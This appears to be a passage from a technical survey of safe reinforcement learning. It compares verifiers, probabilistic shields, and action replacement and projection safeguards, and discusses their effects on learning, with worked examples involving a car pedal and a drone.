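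All seven methods need a model that covers the real behaviour of the system, so the table lists only what they need in addition.

| Method | Further inputs | Before operation | At each step | Growth of cost | Main source of conservatism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model checking | Temporal-logic rule, discrete states | Build automaton, mark losing states | Look up action | Exponential in number of states (offline) and formula length (online) | Coarse discrete states |
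| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Forbidden region, disturbance bound | Solve worst-case game on a grid | Read off value | Exponential in state dimensions | Disturbance bound, grid |
| Set-based reachability | Bounds on all uncertainties | Little | Enclose reachable states | Polynomial in state dimensions for most shapes | Growing enclosures |
| Control invariant set | Constraints, disturbance bound | Compute set and controller | One-step containment check | Depends on set shape; converting to inequalities is expensive | Set smaller than necessary |
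| Control barrier function | Control-affine dynamics, function h | Find h | Evaluate one inequality | Finding h can be exponential in dimension | Choice of h and α |
| Robust predictive control | Terminal set, disturbance bound | Compute terminal set | Search for a safe plan | Increases with plan length; fast systems often need linear models | Short plans, small terminal set |
| Theorem proving | Formal rule, conditions for actions | Prove conditions sufficient | Evaluate conditions | No general rate in the survey; mostly expert effort | Conditions stricter than necessary |

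No verification method is best in every respect. Methods that do their computation before operation respond quickly but can't easily adapt to unplanned obstacles, while methods that predict at each step can adapt but may be too slow. Verifiers can also differ in how conservative they are, so when two safeguards use different verifiers, it is unfair to attribute the difference in their results to the safeguards alone.

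### What a verifier can supply to a safeguard

A verifier may supply anything from a single yes or no to the whole verified action set. The output determines which categories of safeguard can use it:

| Output | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no for one action | Yes, with a backup or by testing random samples | Only roughly, by testing nearby actions | Yes, for a short list of discrete actions |
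| One backup action | Yes, together with a yes-or-no check | No | No |
| Constraints on the action | Yes, any action that satisfies them will do | Yes | Only if the agent can choose directly from the set they describe |
| Whole verified action set | Yes | Yes, if actions have a distance | Yes |

Model checking and theorem proving check whether each discrete action is safe, which gives the whole verified set if there are few actions. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability checks whether an action is safe and also provides a backup action, so it suits failsafe replacement. Barrier functions provide constraints, and predictive control provides both constraints and a backup plan. A control invariant set comes with a backup controller and, for linear motion like the drone's, also gives the whole verified set.

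Set-based reachability can always check whether a given action is safe, but it yields constraints or the full set of safe actions only if the verifier can express how the reachable set changes with the action. Krasowski and colleagues note that a failsafe controller is the only feasible option when computing the verified set takes too long.

### When a small risk is allowed

The safety function φ(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. This is enough when the specification allows no risk, but not when it allows a forbidden state with a probability of, say, 50 percent.

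Suppose that a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a trapdoor, and that a 50 percent risk of failure is acceptable. An agent that would use the trapdoor in only one room is then acceptable, but an agent that would use it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes which door the agent chooses in the room it has entered, but not which it would have chosen in the other. It must therefore either allow both trapdoors, which permits certain failure, or block at least one, which interferes with an acceptable agent.

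Heck and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, sometimes no shield can be both safe and free of unnecessary interference. The classical shield is both when the limit is zero. Because of the impossibility result, they build shields that give up some permissiveness. These shields start out strict and allow more choices based on what agents have tried before, as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

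In a drone delivery task that limited the probability of reaching a bad state to 20 percent, the classical shield allowed 21 percent of a reward-seeking agent's choices. A shield that expanded during operation allowed 54 percent, and the probability of reaching a bad state was 16 percent. In a power management task with a 1 percent limit, a version of the δ-shield allowed every choice, and the agent had a 48 percent probability of reaching a bad state. The safe shields were reasonably fast, and the expanding shield handled around 900 queries per second in the largest environment, which had about 87,000 states. All these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly.

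Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the two-room problem by making the agent allocate its risk in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the risk limit. At each step, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected budget must not exceed the current one. With a budget of 0.5, it could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second before the coin lands. Under mild assumptions, this shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues, because the shield now has information about the path not taken.

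### When the model comes from data

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a verifier can estimate them from samples, but a simple estimate can make an action look safer than it is. If an action has been tried 100 times without a crash, its estimated crash probability is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval of the kind that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use extends to 3.6 percent. After 10,000 tries without a crash, it extends to about 0.04 percent. The upper limit never reaches zero, so samples alone cannot support a hard guarantee. To rule out an unseen transition, the verifier needs a further assumption, such as a known minimum probability for every transition that exists.

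Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute their shield for the worst probabilities within these intervals, with an overall confidence of 95 percent. In their experiments, shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, while these robust shields met it. With too few samples, no robust shield could be built in some tasks, and in the others the agent earned less reward until more data arrived. The proof is stronger evidence that the robust shields are safe than the measured safety rates are, because each measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. The samples came from a simulator in which the researchers could try every action in every state, including dangerous ones.

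Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with a fixed dataset instead. They assume that the unsafe states and the possible transitions are known, but the transition probabilities are not. They use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate intervals for these probabilities. With 100 samples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 14 percentage points on either side, so the shield needs a lot of data before it can allow many actions. They also calculate risk only from the current state onwards, so the shield, like a δ-shield, does not limit the total risk.

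*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) learns the dynamics of a continuous system while the agent trains. The shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and a backup controller then took over. A Gaussian process gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The agent may take the proposed action if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one also lies in a control invariant set. In one dimension, the mean plus and minus z standard deviations must stay within the limits, where z depends on the tolerated risk.

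At a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through a 1,000-step episode is only about 90 percent. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the true distributions are close enough to normal. Even then, the bound may be optimistic, because z comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution. For a tolerated risk of 1 in 100,000, a two-dimensional ellipse sized by this z misses about 11 in 100,000 states. The method also needs the backup controller and its invariant set in advance, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics it treats as unknown.

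Goodall's shielded agents had no violations at the end of training in any of ten tasks. Some violations occurred early on, before the learned model was accurate, so the method does not provide a hard guarantee during training. In the most complex task, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state dimensions, the shield intervened at every step. The learned policy therefore never controlled the robot, and the perfect safety record was due to the backup controller.

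## Action replacement

Of the three ways to handle unsafe actions, replacement asks the least of the agent and the verifier. It needs no measure of distance between actions and no policy that accepts a mask. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent draws a proposed action a from its policy π(a | s).
2. The verifier evaluates φ(s, a).
3. If φ(s, a) = 1, the safeguard executes a unchanged.
4. If φ(s, a) = 0, the safeguard executes a substitute ψ(s) from the verified action set A_φ(s).

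Both outcomes are verified actions, so the induction proof guarantees safety for any replacement function ψ. The choice of ψ does affect how much computation each step takes and what the agent experiences.

### Choosing the substitute

One option is to draw the replacement uniformly at random from the verified set. With discrete actions, the verifier tests every action and the safeguard draws from those that pass, so computation grows linearly with the number of actions. With continuous actions, the safeguard needs a description of the verified set that it can sample from. Otherwise, it has to draw from the whole action space until an action passes. If the verified set covers 60 percent of a single action dimension, this takes 1.7 draws on average. With ten dimensions and 60 percent coverage of each, only 0.6 percent of draws pass and the average rises to about 165. Because no fixed number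 of draws guarantees a verified action, a machine with a fixed control cycle would still need a backup.

A failsafe controller supplies that backup directly, and its computation does not depend on the number of actions. It works for both discrete and continuous action spaces. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, however, the controller computed continuous commands, which might not appear in a discrete agent's list of actions. A command outside that list is still safe, but the agent cannot learn from it as if it had chosen it.

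Failsafe controllers are often designed to be cautious. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues (2019) argue that the evasive action of a Hamilton-Jacobi safeguard performs better than projection in uncertain real environments, presumably because it leaves more room for model errors.

The agent has more influence when it can rank alternative actions. In the post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can submit a single action or rank several, up to all of them. If no submitted action is safe, the shield executes an "arbitrary but fixed" safe action. The survey describes this fallback as random sampling, which is a different replacement function. Rankings suit discrete actions because an agent that estimates Q-values can sort the actions by those values. With continuous actions, the agent could submit only a finite list of candidates.

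*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao et al., 2020) looks for a substitute near the rejected action and keeps a failsafe action in reserve. The agent chooses the parameters of a short trajectory instead of a motor command. Before operation, software computes the states that the robot could reach while following each trajectory, given a known but uncertain model. Picking the closest verified sample requires a measure of distance between actions, so the method suits continuous actions but not most discrete ones.

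*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim et al., 2022) replaces random sampling with a directed search. When the reachable sets of the agent's plan overlap an obstacle, the safeguard computes the gradient of the collision check and shifts the plan until the overlap disappears. It accepts the new plan only if it includes a failsafe manoeuvre. The search can fail, and it requires continuous actions because discrete actions cannot be adjusted in small steps along a gradient.

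| Substitute | Needs with discrete actions | Needs with continuous actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random verified action | A check of every action | A verified set to sample from, or repeated draws and a backup |
| Failsafe action | A backup controller, whose command may be outside the agent's list | A backup controller |
| Highest-ranked verified action | A ranking and a backup | A finite list of candidates and a backup |
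| Closest verified sample | A meaningful distance between actions, and a backup | A distance, a check for each sample, and a backup |
| Gradient search | Not applicable | A collision check with a gradient, and a failsafe manoeuvre |

The last three substitutes depend on the agent's proposal as well as the state, so they do not strictly fit the definition ψ(s).

There is little evidence about which substitute is best. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy management by Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in which failsafe replacement outperformed random replacement. Agents using either method performed better at the start of training than an agent without a safeguard. Failsafe replacement may have done well there because the failsafe action also earned a high reward. A backup that parks a car at the roadside would be just as safe but would bring the agent little reward.

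### Replacement in the running example

The untrained agent draws its pedal position uniformly from [−1, 1], so the probability density is 0.5. The safety function accepts [−1, 0.2] and rejects the remaining 40 percent of proposals. Random replacement spreads this probability of 0.4 evenly over the accepted interval, which has length 1.2. This adds 0.4 / 1.2 ≈ 0.33 to the density there, so the executed actions have a density of about 0.83.

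With a failsafe controller that brakes fully, the density on [−1, 0.2] stays at 0.5 and the remaining probability of 0.4 falls on the action −1. The average executed position is −0.64, compared with −0.4 under random replacement. The agent often experiences full braking and learns relatively little about the other verified actions.

With sampling near the proposal, the car sometimes rolls on gently and sometimes brakes fully. Suppose the agent proposes 0.8 and the safeguard draws ten alternatives uniformly from within 0.7 of it, which means from [0.1, 1] because the pedal stops at 1. Only draws between 0.1 and 0.2 pass, so each has a one in nine chance of passing. At least one of the ten passes about 69 percent of the time, and the car then rolls on gently. In the other 31 percent of cases, it brakes fully.

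Random replacement helps an untrained agent to explore, but it can hinder the agent later. Suppose the agent has learned that 0.2 is the best position and draws its actions from a narrow bell curve around it. Half of its proposals then fall slightly above 0.2, and the safeguard replaces each with a random action, which may be anything up to full braking. This is not unusual, because the best action often lies near the edge of the verified set.

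### How replacement changes the decision process

An agent with a safeguard no longer learns in the original Markov decision process. If the agent proposes 0.8 and the safeguard replaces it, the car responds to the substitute, so from the agent's point of view the action 0.8 has a different effect. Hunt and colleagues (2021) described this change for discrete actions with uniform random replacement, and Krasowski and colleagues extended it to continuous actions and other replacement functions.

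Let π_r(b | s) be the probability that the safeguard chooses b as the substitute in state s. This probability is zero for every action outside A_φ(s). If the agent proposes a verified action, the next state follows the original transition function. If it proposes any other action, the safeguard first draws b, and the next state then follows T(s, b, s′). Summing over all possible substitutes gives the new transition function:

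- T_φ(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if φ(s, a) = 1
- T_φ(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π_r(b | s) T(s, b, s′) otherwise

The expected reward changes in the same way:

- r_φ(s, a) = r(s, a) if φ(s, a) = 1
- r_φ(s, a) = Σ_b π_r(b | s) r(s, b) otherwise

For continuous actions, the sums become integrals over the verified set. With a failsafe controller, only one substitute action has positive probability, so each sum has a single term.

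The proposed action a does not appear on the right-hand side of either "otherwise" line. All rejected actions in a state therefore have the same consequences, and the agent cannot learn from them that 0.3 was nearly acceptable and 1 was not. Suppose the reward equals the pedal position. Under random replacement, every proposal above 0.2 earns −0.4 on average, which is more than the −0.7 earned by proposing moderate braking at −0.7. An agent that compared only these two options would learn to press the throttle and leave the braking to the safeguard. With the failsafe controller, every rejected proposal earns −1, the lowest reward available. With either replacement method, the best proposal is 0.2.

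The new process is an ordinary Markov decision process as long as π_r stays the same throughout training. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with their shield. The substitute actions may depend on the state and the agent's ranking, but their probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also observe everything that the shield's decision depends on, such as the time since the valve last moved in the water tank example.

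### Four ways to record a replaced action

After each step, the agent learns from a record of the state, the action, the next state and the reward. When the safeguard has executed ã instead of the proposed action a, it is not obvious which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four versions of this record, called learning tuples. The last column shows each version for an example in which the agent proposes 0.8, the safeguard brakes fully, the reward equals the executed pedal position and the penalty is 0.5.

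| Learning tuple | What the agent records | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | (s, a, s′, r(s, ã)) | (s, 0.8, s′, −1) |
| Adaption penalty | (s, a, s′, r(s, ã) − penalty) | (s, 0.8, s′, −1.5) |
| Safe action | (s, ã, s′, r(s, ã)) | (s, −1, s′, −1) |
| Both | The adaption penalty and safe action tuples | (s, 0.8, s′, −1.5) and (s, −1, s′, −1) |

The recorded next state is always the one the environment actually reached. If the safeguard did not intervene, a = ã and there is no penalty, so all four options give the same record.

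The naive tuple correctly describes the altered process, in which proposing 0.8 leads to braking, while the safe action tuple correctly describes the original process, in which −1 leads to braking. The two tuples suit different algorithms.

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. Suppose a PPO agent has five pedal positions, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and chooses each with probability 0.2. The safeguard replaces 0.5 and 1 with full braking (−1), so the car executes −1 in 60 percent of steps. With the safe action tuple, −1 appears in the data three times as often as the policy chose it and gets three times its proper weight in the update, while 0.5 and 1 do not appear at all. The naive tuple avoids this problem because it records the action the policy chose. Krasowski and colleagues found that the safe action tuple harmed PPO's training,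 and they recommend it only for off-policy algorithms.

The safe action tuple causes a problem for off-policy algorithms too. It never records the outcome of proposing 0.8, so if the critic overestimates the value of 0.8, no data will correct the estimate, and the agent may keep proposing 0.8 indefinitely. Using both tuples solves this problem.

An adaption penalty gives the agent a direct signal that the safeguard rejected its proposed action. In principle, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the best verified action itself. A agent with discrete actions cannot do this if the best substitute is a failsafe command outside its action set. An agent that explores with random noise may also stay further from the safety boundary than necessary, because noise sometimes pushes nearby proposals across it. Krasowski and colleagues warn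 that other tasks may need careful tuning of the penalty, and that an agent might learn to avoid penalties in ways that worsen its task performance.

A grid-world experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues shows that these four options are not exhaustive. A robot had to visit two regions in a given order without hitting the walls or another moving robot. It learned from the executed action and every rejected action in its ranking, so a ranking of three unsafe actions produced four updates in one step. The agent that submitted three actions and received no penalties combined the naive and safe action tuples, a combination missing from the survey's list. Only this agent found the shortest path, and the others settled on longer ones. The penalties should not have changed which path was best, so the difference probably came from limited exploration or training.

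The safeguard has to stay in place after training with any of these tuples. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions whose substitutes work well. A penalty discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy makes none.

### The best achievable return

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielding did not reduce agents' performance in their experiments, although engineers often assume that safeguards do. In the video game Seaquest, the shielded agent performed as well as the unshielded one. In the water tank experiment, agents with and without a shield both learned the best policy, but the shielded agents learned it considerably sooner.

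Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the loss is avoidable under certain conditions. They look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid a set of failure states with probability 1. Let Ω* be the largest control invariant set that contains no failure state. In a state in Ω*, an action is safe if every possible next state also lies in Ω*. The theorem rests on these assumptions, apart from some technical conditions on the spaces and functions:

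- Ω* is not empty, and every training episode starts in it.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- There is a perfect filter f that does not change over time. For every proposal a, the executed action f(s, a) is safe, and if a is already safe, then f(s, a) = a.

The last assumption is by far the most demanding. It requires A_φ(s) = A_safe(s), so the safety function cannot be conservative. The assumption does not restrict how the filter chooses a substitute for an unsafe action.

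The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges for ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges for the filtered process, provided its other requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there. Third, if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, it also comes within ε of the best return any safe policy can achieve when executed through the same filter.

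The proof of the third part compares two ways to calculate the value of a state. In the filtered process, the agent chooses from all actions, and the best value is

max over a in A of r(s, f(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, f(s, a)].

In the original process with only safe actions, the best value is

max over b in A_safe(s) of r(s, b) + γ E[V(s′) | s, b].

As the action a ranges over all actions, f(s, a) takes every value in A_safe(s), because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, and no other value, because the filter always returns a safe action. The two maxima are therefore equal for any function V. Since γ is less than 1, repeating either calculation converges to a single value function, which is the same for both. A policy in the filtered process produces the same states and rewards as its filtered actions produce in the original process, so its return is also the same.

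This argument extends to cases outside the theorem. The filter f is a fixed rule, but random replacement would give the same maximum, because an average over safe actions is never better than the best of them. If the safety function is conservative, the proof still works with A_φ(s) in place of A_safe(s), so the agent can achieve the best return possible with verified actions. In the running example, if 0.3 were truly safe and more throttle always earned more, the agent would lose the extra reward for throttle between 0.2 and 0.3, however the safeguard handled rejected actions. The same reasoning covers projection, as well as masking if the agent can choose from the whole verified set. So when two safeguards share a safety function but their agents earn different rewards, the likely cause is how well the agents learned, not the best return available to them.

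The theorem does not establish how long learning takes, and deep reinforcement learning usually has no proof of convergence. The theorem also does not cover a filter added only after training. A policy trained without the filter is optimal for the unfiltered process, and earlier studies that Oh and colleagues cite found that it may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the system oscillate as the filter repeatedly overrides them.

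### Experiments on Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A two-wheeled car inside a square wall either drove past four pillars to a goal (Goal) or circled quickly near a marked line (Circle). The agents used SAC, and a learned fallback policy replaced rejected actions. One filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe the current state was to decide when to intervene. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

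The team compared these agents with ordinary SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation, and with constrained policy optimization, a soft-constraint method. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method. On Goal, both filtered agents matched ordinary SAC, and constrained policy optimization caught up only after a longer run. On Circle, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned fastest and earned the highest return. The researchers suggest that without the filter, a fast car near a wall wastes many attempts on crashes. On Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter helped less.

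These results fit the theorem but do not test it directly. Neither filter was perfect, and nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks, so an agent that beats ordinary SAC may still be well below that optimum. Some choices also favoured the filtered agents. The team tried several thresholds for the network-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations. Constrained policy optimization used networks with 64 neurons per layer, against 256 for the SAC agents, although the paper describes model capacity as identical.

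The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy. The team had already trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal, and it presumably crashed many times while learning what to avoid. Such crashes are acceptable in a simulator, but a physical car would need a fallback verified without them.

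## Action projection

Random replacement can answer a proposal that is only slightly too fast with full braking. Action projection instead executes the verified action closest to the proposal. When the agent proposes a in state s, the safeguard solves this optimisation problem:

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1.

It then executes the solution, ã. If the proposed action is already verified, the safeguard leaves it unchanged because its distance from itself is zero. The solution is always in the verified action set, so the induction proof also covers projection.

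Markgraf and colleagues use the Euclidean distance and assume that the verified action set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This ensures that exactly one verified action is closest to the proposed action. Without convexity, two actions can be equally close. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, for example, a tiny change in the proposed action may switch the executed action from one side to the other.

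The drone above the triangular yard shows how projection works in two dimensions. Its verified actions satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.4, so the verifier rejected the proposed action (1, −0.5), whose components sum to 0.5. The shortest path back to the verified set is perpendicular to the boundary, so the safeguard subtracts 0.05 from each component and executes (0.95, −0.55).

### Barrier functions and quadratic programs

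A control barrier function makes the problem easy to solve. Once the state is known, everything in the barrier condition ∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)â) ≥ −α(h(s)) except â is a fixed number, so the condition has the form p · â ≥ q, with

- p = b(s)ᵀ∇h(s)
- q = −α(h(s)) − ∇h(s) · m(s).

The safeguard minimises the squared distance ‖â − a‖² under this linear constraint. This is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. When there is only one constraint and a violates it, the solution is ã = a + p(q − p · a)/‖p‖².

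For the robot that must stay 1 metre from a wall, the constraint was a ≤ 0.5(d − 1). At a distance of 5 metres, p = −1 and q = −2. If the agent proposes 3 m/s, the formula gives 3 − 1 = 2 m/s, the highest speed the constraint allows.

Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and colleagues (2019) that saves some of this computation. A neural network predicts the correction and adds it to the proposed action before the solver runs. The shifted action often passes the check. If it fails, the solver corrects it, so the guarantee does not depend on the network.

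Control invariant sets can also lead to a quadratic program. The drone's check needed the set as a list of inequalities, which takes a lot of computation in higher dimensions. Markgraf and colleagues avoid computing this list by comparing two zonotopes directly. A zonotope with centre c₁ and generators G₁ lies inside another with centre c₂ and generators G₂ if some matrix Γ and vector ω satisfy G₁ = G₂Γ and c₂ − c₁ = G₂ω, and the absolute values in each row of Γ and ω together add up to at most 1. The safeguard solves for Γ and ω along with the action. This adds many unknowns, so each step takes longer.

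### Planning into a safe set

Predictive control replaces the single constraint with constraints on a whole plan, which must stay in S_safe and end in the terminal set M. The safeguard looks for such a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposed action. The rest of the plan proves that a safe continuation exists, and the agent may never follow it.

In the earlier example of a car 41 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, the verifier rejected the proposal to keep the speed for another tenth of a second. Projection changes this action to braking at about 2.5 m/s² for that tenth of a second, which is just enough if the car can then brake at the full 5 m/s² until it stops. A failsafe controller would have braked fully at once.

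### Projection in the running example

Projection moves every pedal position above 0.2, including the proposal of 0.8, to 0.2. The untrained agent draws uniformly from [−1, 1], so projection puts 40 percent of the probability on 0.2 and leaves the other 60 percent spread over [−1, 0.2]. The average executed position is −0.16, compared with −0.4 under random replacement and −0.64 with a failsafe controller that brakes fully.

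The agent therefore tries the boundary of the verified set far more often than any action inside it. This helps if the best action lies on the boundary. A trained agent that draws its proposals from a narrow bell curve around 0.2 executes exactly 0.2 half the time. Random replacement would have made it brake arbitrarily in those cases. If the best action is −0.3, however, the agent learns little about that action from its many visits to 0.2.

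### Rounding errors and drift towards the boundary

In theory, the optimisation problem always has a solution because every verified state has at least one verified action, but Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could make it infeasible. For example, after the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, it is exactly on the border of its control invariant set, and only full braking keeps it inside. If the computed braking was slightly too weak, the car is now just outside the set and no action passes the check.

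If the projection fails, a safeguard based on predictive control can fall back on its last successful plan, while other projection methods need a failsafe controller. In practice, projection therefore often includes a form of action replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that projecting onto the boundary of the verified action set often leaves a much smaller set for the next step, as the car illustrates. A few unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the set to almost nothing. They suggest that future methods project to a point some distance inside the set, with a margin that the agent could learn. In the running example, a margin of 0.05 would move the proposed action from 0.8 to 0.15. This would leave a larger verified set for the next step and more tolerance for rounding errors, but the agent would lose some reward wherever the boundary action is best.

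### Actions without a distance

Discrete actions may have no natural distance between them. If a programmer numbers "turn left", "wait" and "turn right" as 0, 1 and 2, "wait" is the closest substitute for "turn left", but a different numbering could make "turn right" the closest without any change to the robot or its surroundings. Distance does make sense for pedal positions such as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where a safeguard that rejects 1 can choose 0.

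Continuous actions can raise a similar problem. If an action consists of a steering angle and an acceleration, the closest verified action depends on whether the designer measures the angle in degrees or radians. The choice of unit doesn't affect the safety guarantee, but it changes the experience the agent learns from.

### Action aliasing

Proposals of 0.3, 0.8 and 1 are all executed as 0.2, so they have the same consequences. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. With a single action dimension, aliasing removes every difference between proposals above 0.2, much as replacement does. With more dimensions, projection preserves some of the information. The drone's proposals (1, −0.5), (1.2, −0.3) and (1.5, 0) all lead to (0.95, −0.55) because they lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary, whereas (0.5, 0.2) leads to (0.35, 0.05). At a corner of the verified set, all proposals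 within a wedge lead to the same action.

The safeguard's effect on learning depends on how the designer connects it to the learning algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of connecting them.

In safe environment reinforcement learning, the safeguard counts as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. The critic learns the value Q(s, a) of each proposal. An actor with a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same state, improves by following the critic's slope. But if all aliased proposals have the same value, an accurate critic is flat between them. At 0.8 its slope is zero, so the update leaves the proposal unchanged, even if the best action is −0.3.

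In safe policy reinforcement learning, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates only executed actions, so its slope at 0.2 can correctly point towards −0.3. But to improve the actor, the algorithm must also calculate how the executed action changes when the proposal changes. These rates of change form the Jacobian matrix of the projection. At a proposal of 0.8 the rate is zero, so the critic's slope contributes nothing to the actor's update.

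For the drone, the Jacobian has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If the proposal moves by (0.1, −0.1), parallel to the boundary, the executed action moves by the same amount. If the proposal moves by (0.1, 0.1), the executed action does not change. The matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, so only the part of a change that is parallel to the boundary affects the executed action. At a corner, the rank falls to zero.

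An actor can therefore get stuck under either approach. The policy approach loses the same direction at every update on an unsafe proposal, while the environment approach loses it completely only if the critic is perfect. A learned critic usually has some slope left where the true values are flat. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this makes aliasing less harmful for the environment approach, but the slope could point the wrong way, so the advantage needs experimental support.

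### Gradients through the projection

The formula for the Jacobian comes from Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, who examined how projection affects several kinds of learning algorithm. For a deterministic policy, they multiply the usual gradient by

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along which the active constraints do not change, and H accounts for the curvature of the constraints. If the verified set has flat sides, H is the identity matrix and M = NNᵀ. For the drone, N = (1, −1)/√2, which gives the matrix above. An algorithm that evaluates the critic at the executed action but leaves out M generally follows a biased gradient.

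The correction does not free an actor stuck at 0.8. A small change in the proposed action does not affect the return there, so the correct gradient is zero.

For a randomised policy, policy gradient algorithms usually need the probability density of the executed action. Projection makes this awkward, because 40 percent of the probability can sit on a single point, where no ordinary density exists. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm can use the density of the original proposal instead:

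∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, ã)].

Here the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters, and the advantage A(s, ã) measures how much better the executed action is than the policy's average in that state. The proof first replaces the hard boundary with a smooth barrier, so that different proposals lead to different executed actions and the executed actions have a density. The policy's parameters affect this density only through the probability of the proposal. The formula follows as the barrier becomes arbitrarily steep. In practice, the agent records the proposed action with the observed outcome, as in the naive learning tuple.

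Action projection causes a different problem in Q-learning. Suppose the agent has learned accurate values for the verified interval [−1, 0.2], where −0.3 is best, but its network gives a higher value to the untested action 0.8. The agent proposes 0.8, and the safeguard projects it to 0.2 and executes that, although −0.3 would have been better. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the verified action with the highest Q-value instead of using projection.

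Krasowski and colleagues report in their survey that Gros and colleagues found Q-learning needs no change with the naive tuple, but Gros and colleagues themselves call projection "generally disruptive" for Q-learning. The two statements probably concern different critics. With the naive tuple, the critic also learns from unsafe proposals, so it can learn that 0.8 is worth no more than 0.2. The problem Gros and colleagues describe arises when the critic has learned only the values of verified actions.

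Gros and colleagues' only simulation illustrates the formula for randomised policies. A linear system rotates a point by 20 degrees per step, and the point must stay inside a circle of radius 1. They did not run an agent with an uncorrected gradient for comparison, so the simulation cannot show how much the bias reduces reward. As described, the method would not give a hard safety guarantee in this simulation. The planner's model rotates the point by 25 degrees and moves it 10 percent further out, which can put the prediction 0.14 away from the true position. The safety margin for the first step is only 0.1 and accounts only for the random disturbance.

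### Equal optima and identical updates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the safeguard is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. In both cases, the state leads to a proposed action, which is projected, and the projected action leads to the next state and reward. Only the boundary between agent and environment differs. Any safe policy that is possible with the safeguard in the policy is also possible with it in the environment, because the agent can propose the same safe actions and the projection will leave them unchanged.

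The two approaches can still learn differently, because their updates differ. Markgraf and colleagues identify one case in which the updates coincide at every step. The policy must be randomised, and the algorithm must calculate advantages from a state-value function V(s). It does so by adding up, with decreasing weights, the current and later values of

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

This expression contains rewards and states but no actions, so it doesn't matter whether the algorithm treats a or ã as the agent's action. Both approaches also use the probability of the originally proposed action in the policy gradient, so they produce the same trained networks if given the same initial networks and random draws.

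A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simple on-policy algorithm, meets these conditions. TD3 does not, because its policy is deterministic and its critics take the action as an input. Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO and SAC because these algorithms modify the basic policy gradient and would need much longer derivations.

### Three remedies for aliasing

All three remedies that Markgraf and colleagues test use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w. With w = 1 and an executed action of 0.2, the penalty is 0.36 for a proposal of 0.8 and only 0.01 for a proposal of 0.3, so the agent can distinguish the two proposals again.

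In the environment approach, the designer subtracts this cost from the reward as an adaption penalty. The critic then includes future penalties in its values, so the agent also learns to avoid states in which the safeguard will later have to intervene. Markgraf and colleagues report that Markgraf and Althoff (2023) found that proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none, and that Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on real quadrotors.

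A reward penalty cannot fix the problem with the Jacobian in the policy approach, so researchers add the penalty directly to the actor's training objective. This per-sample loss moves the current proposed action towards the verified set but does not account for later interventions. It is also zero at the boundary, so it cannot move the actor further towards a better action inside the set.

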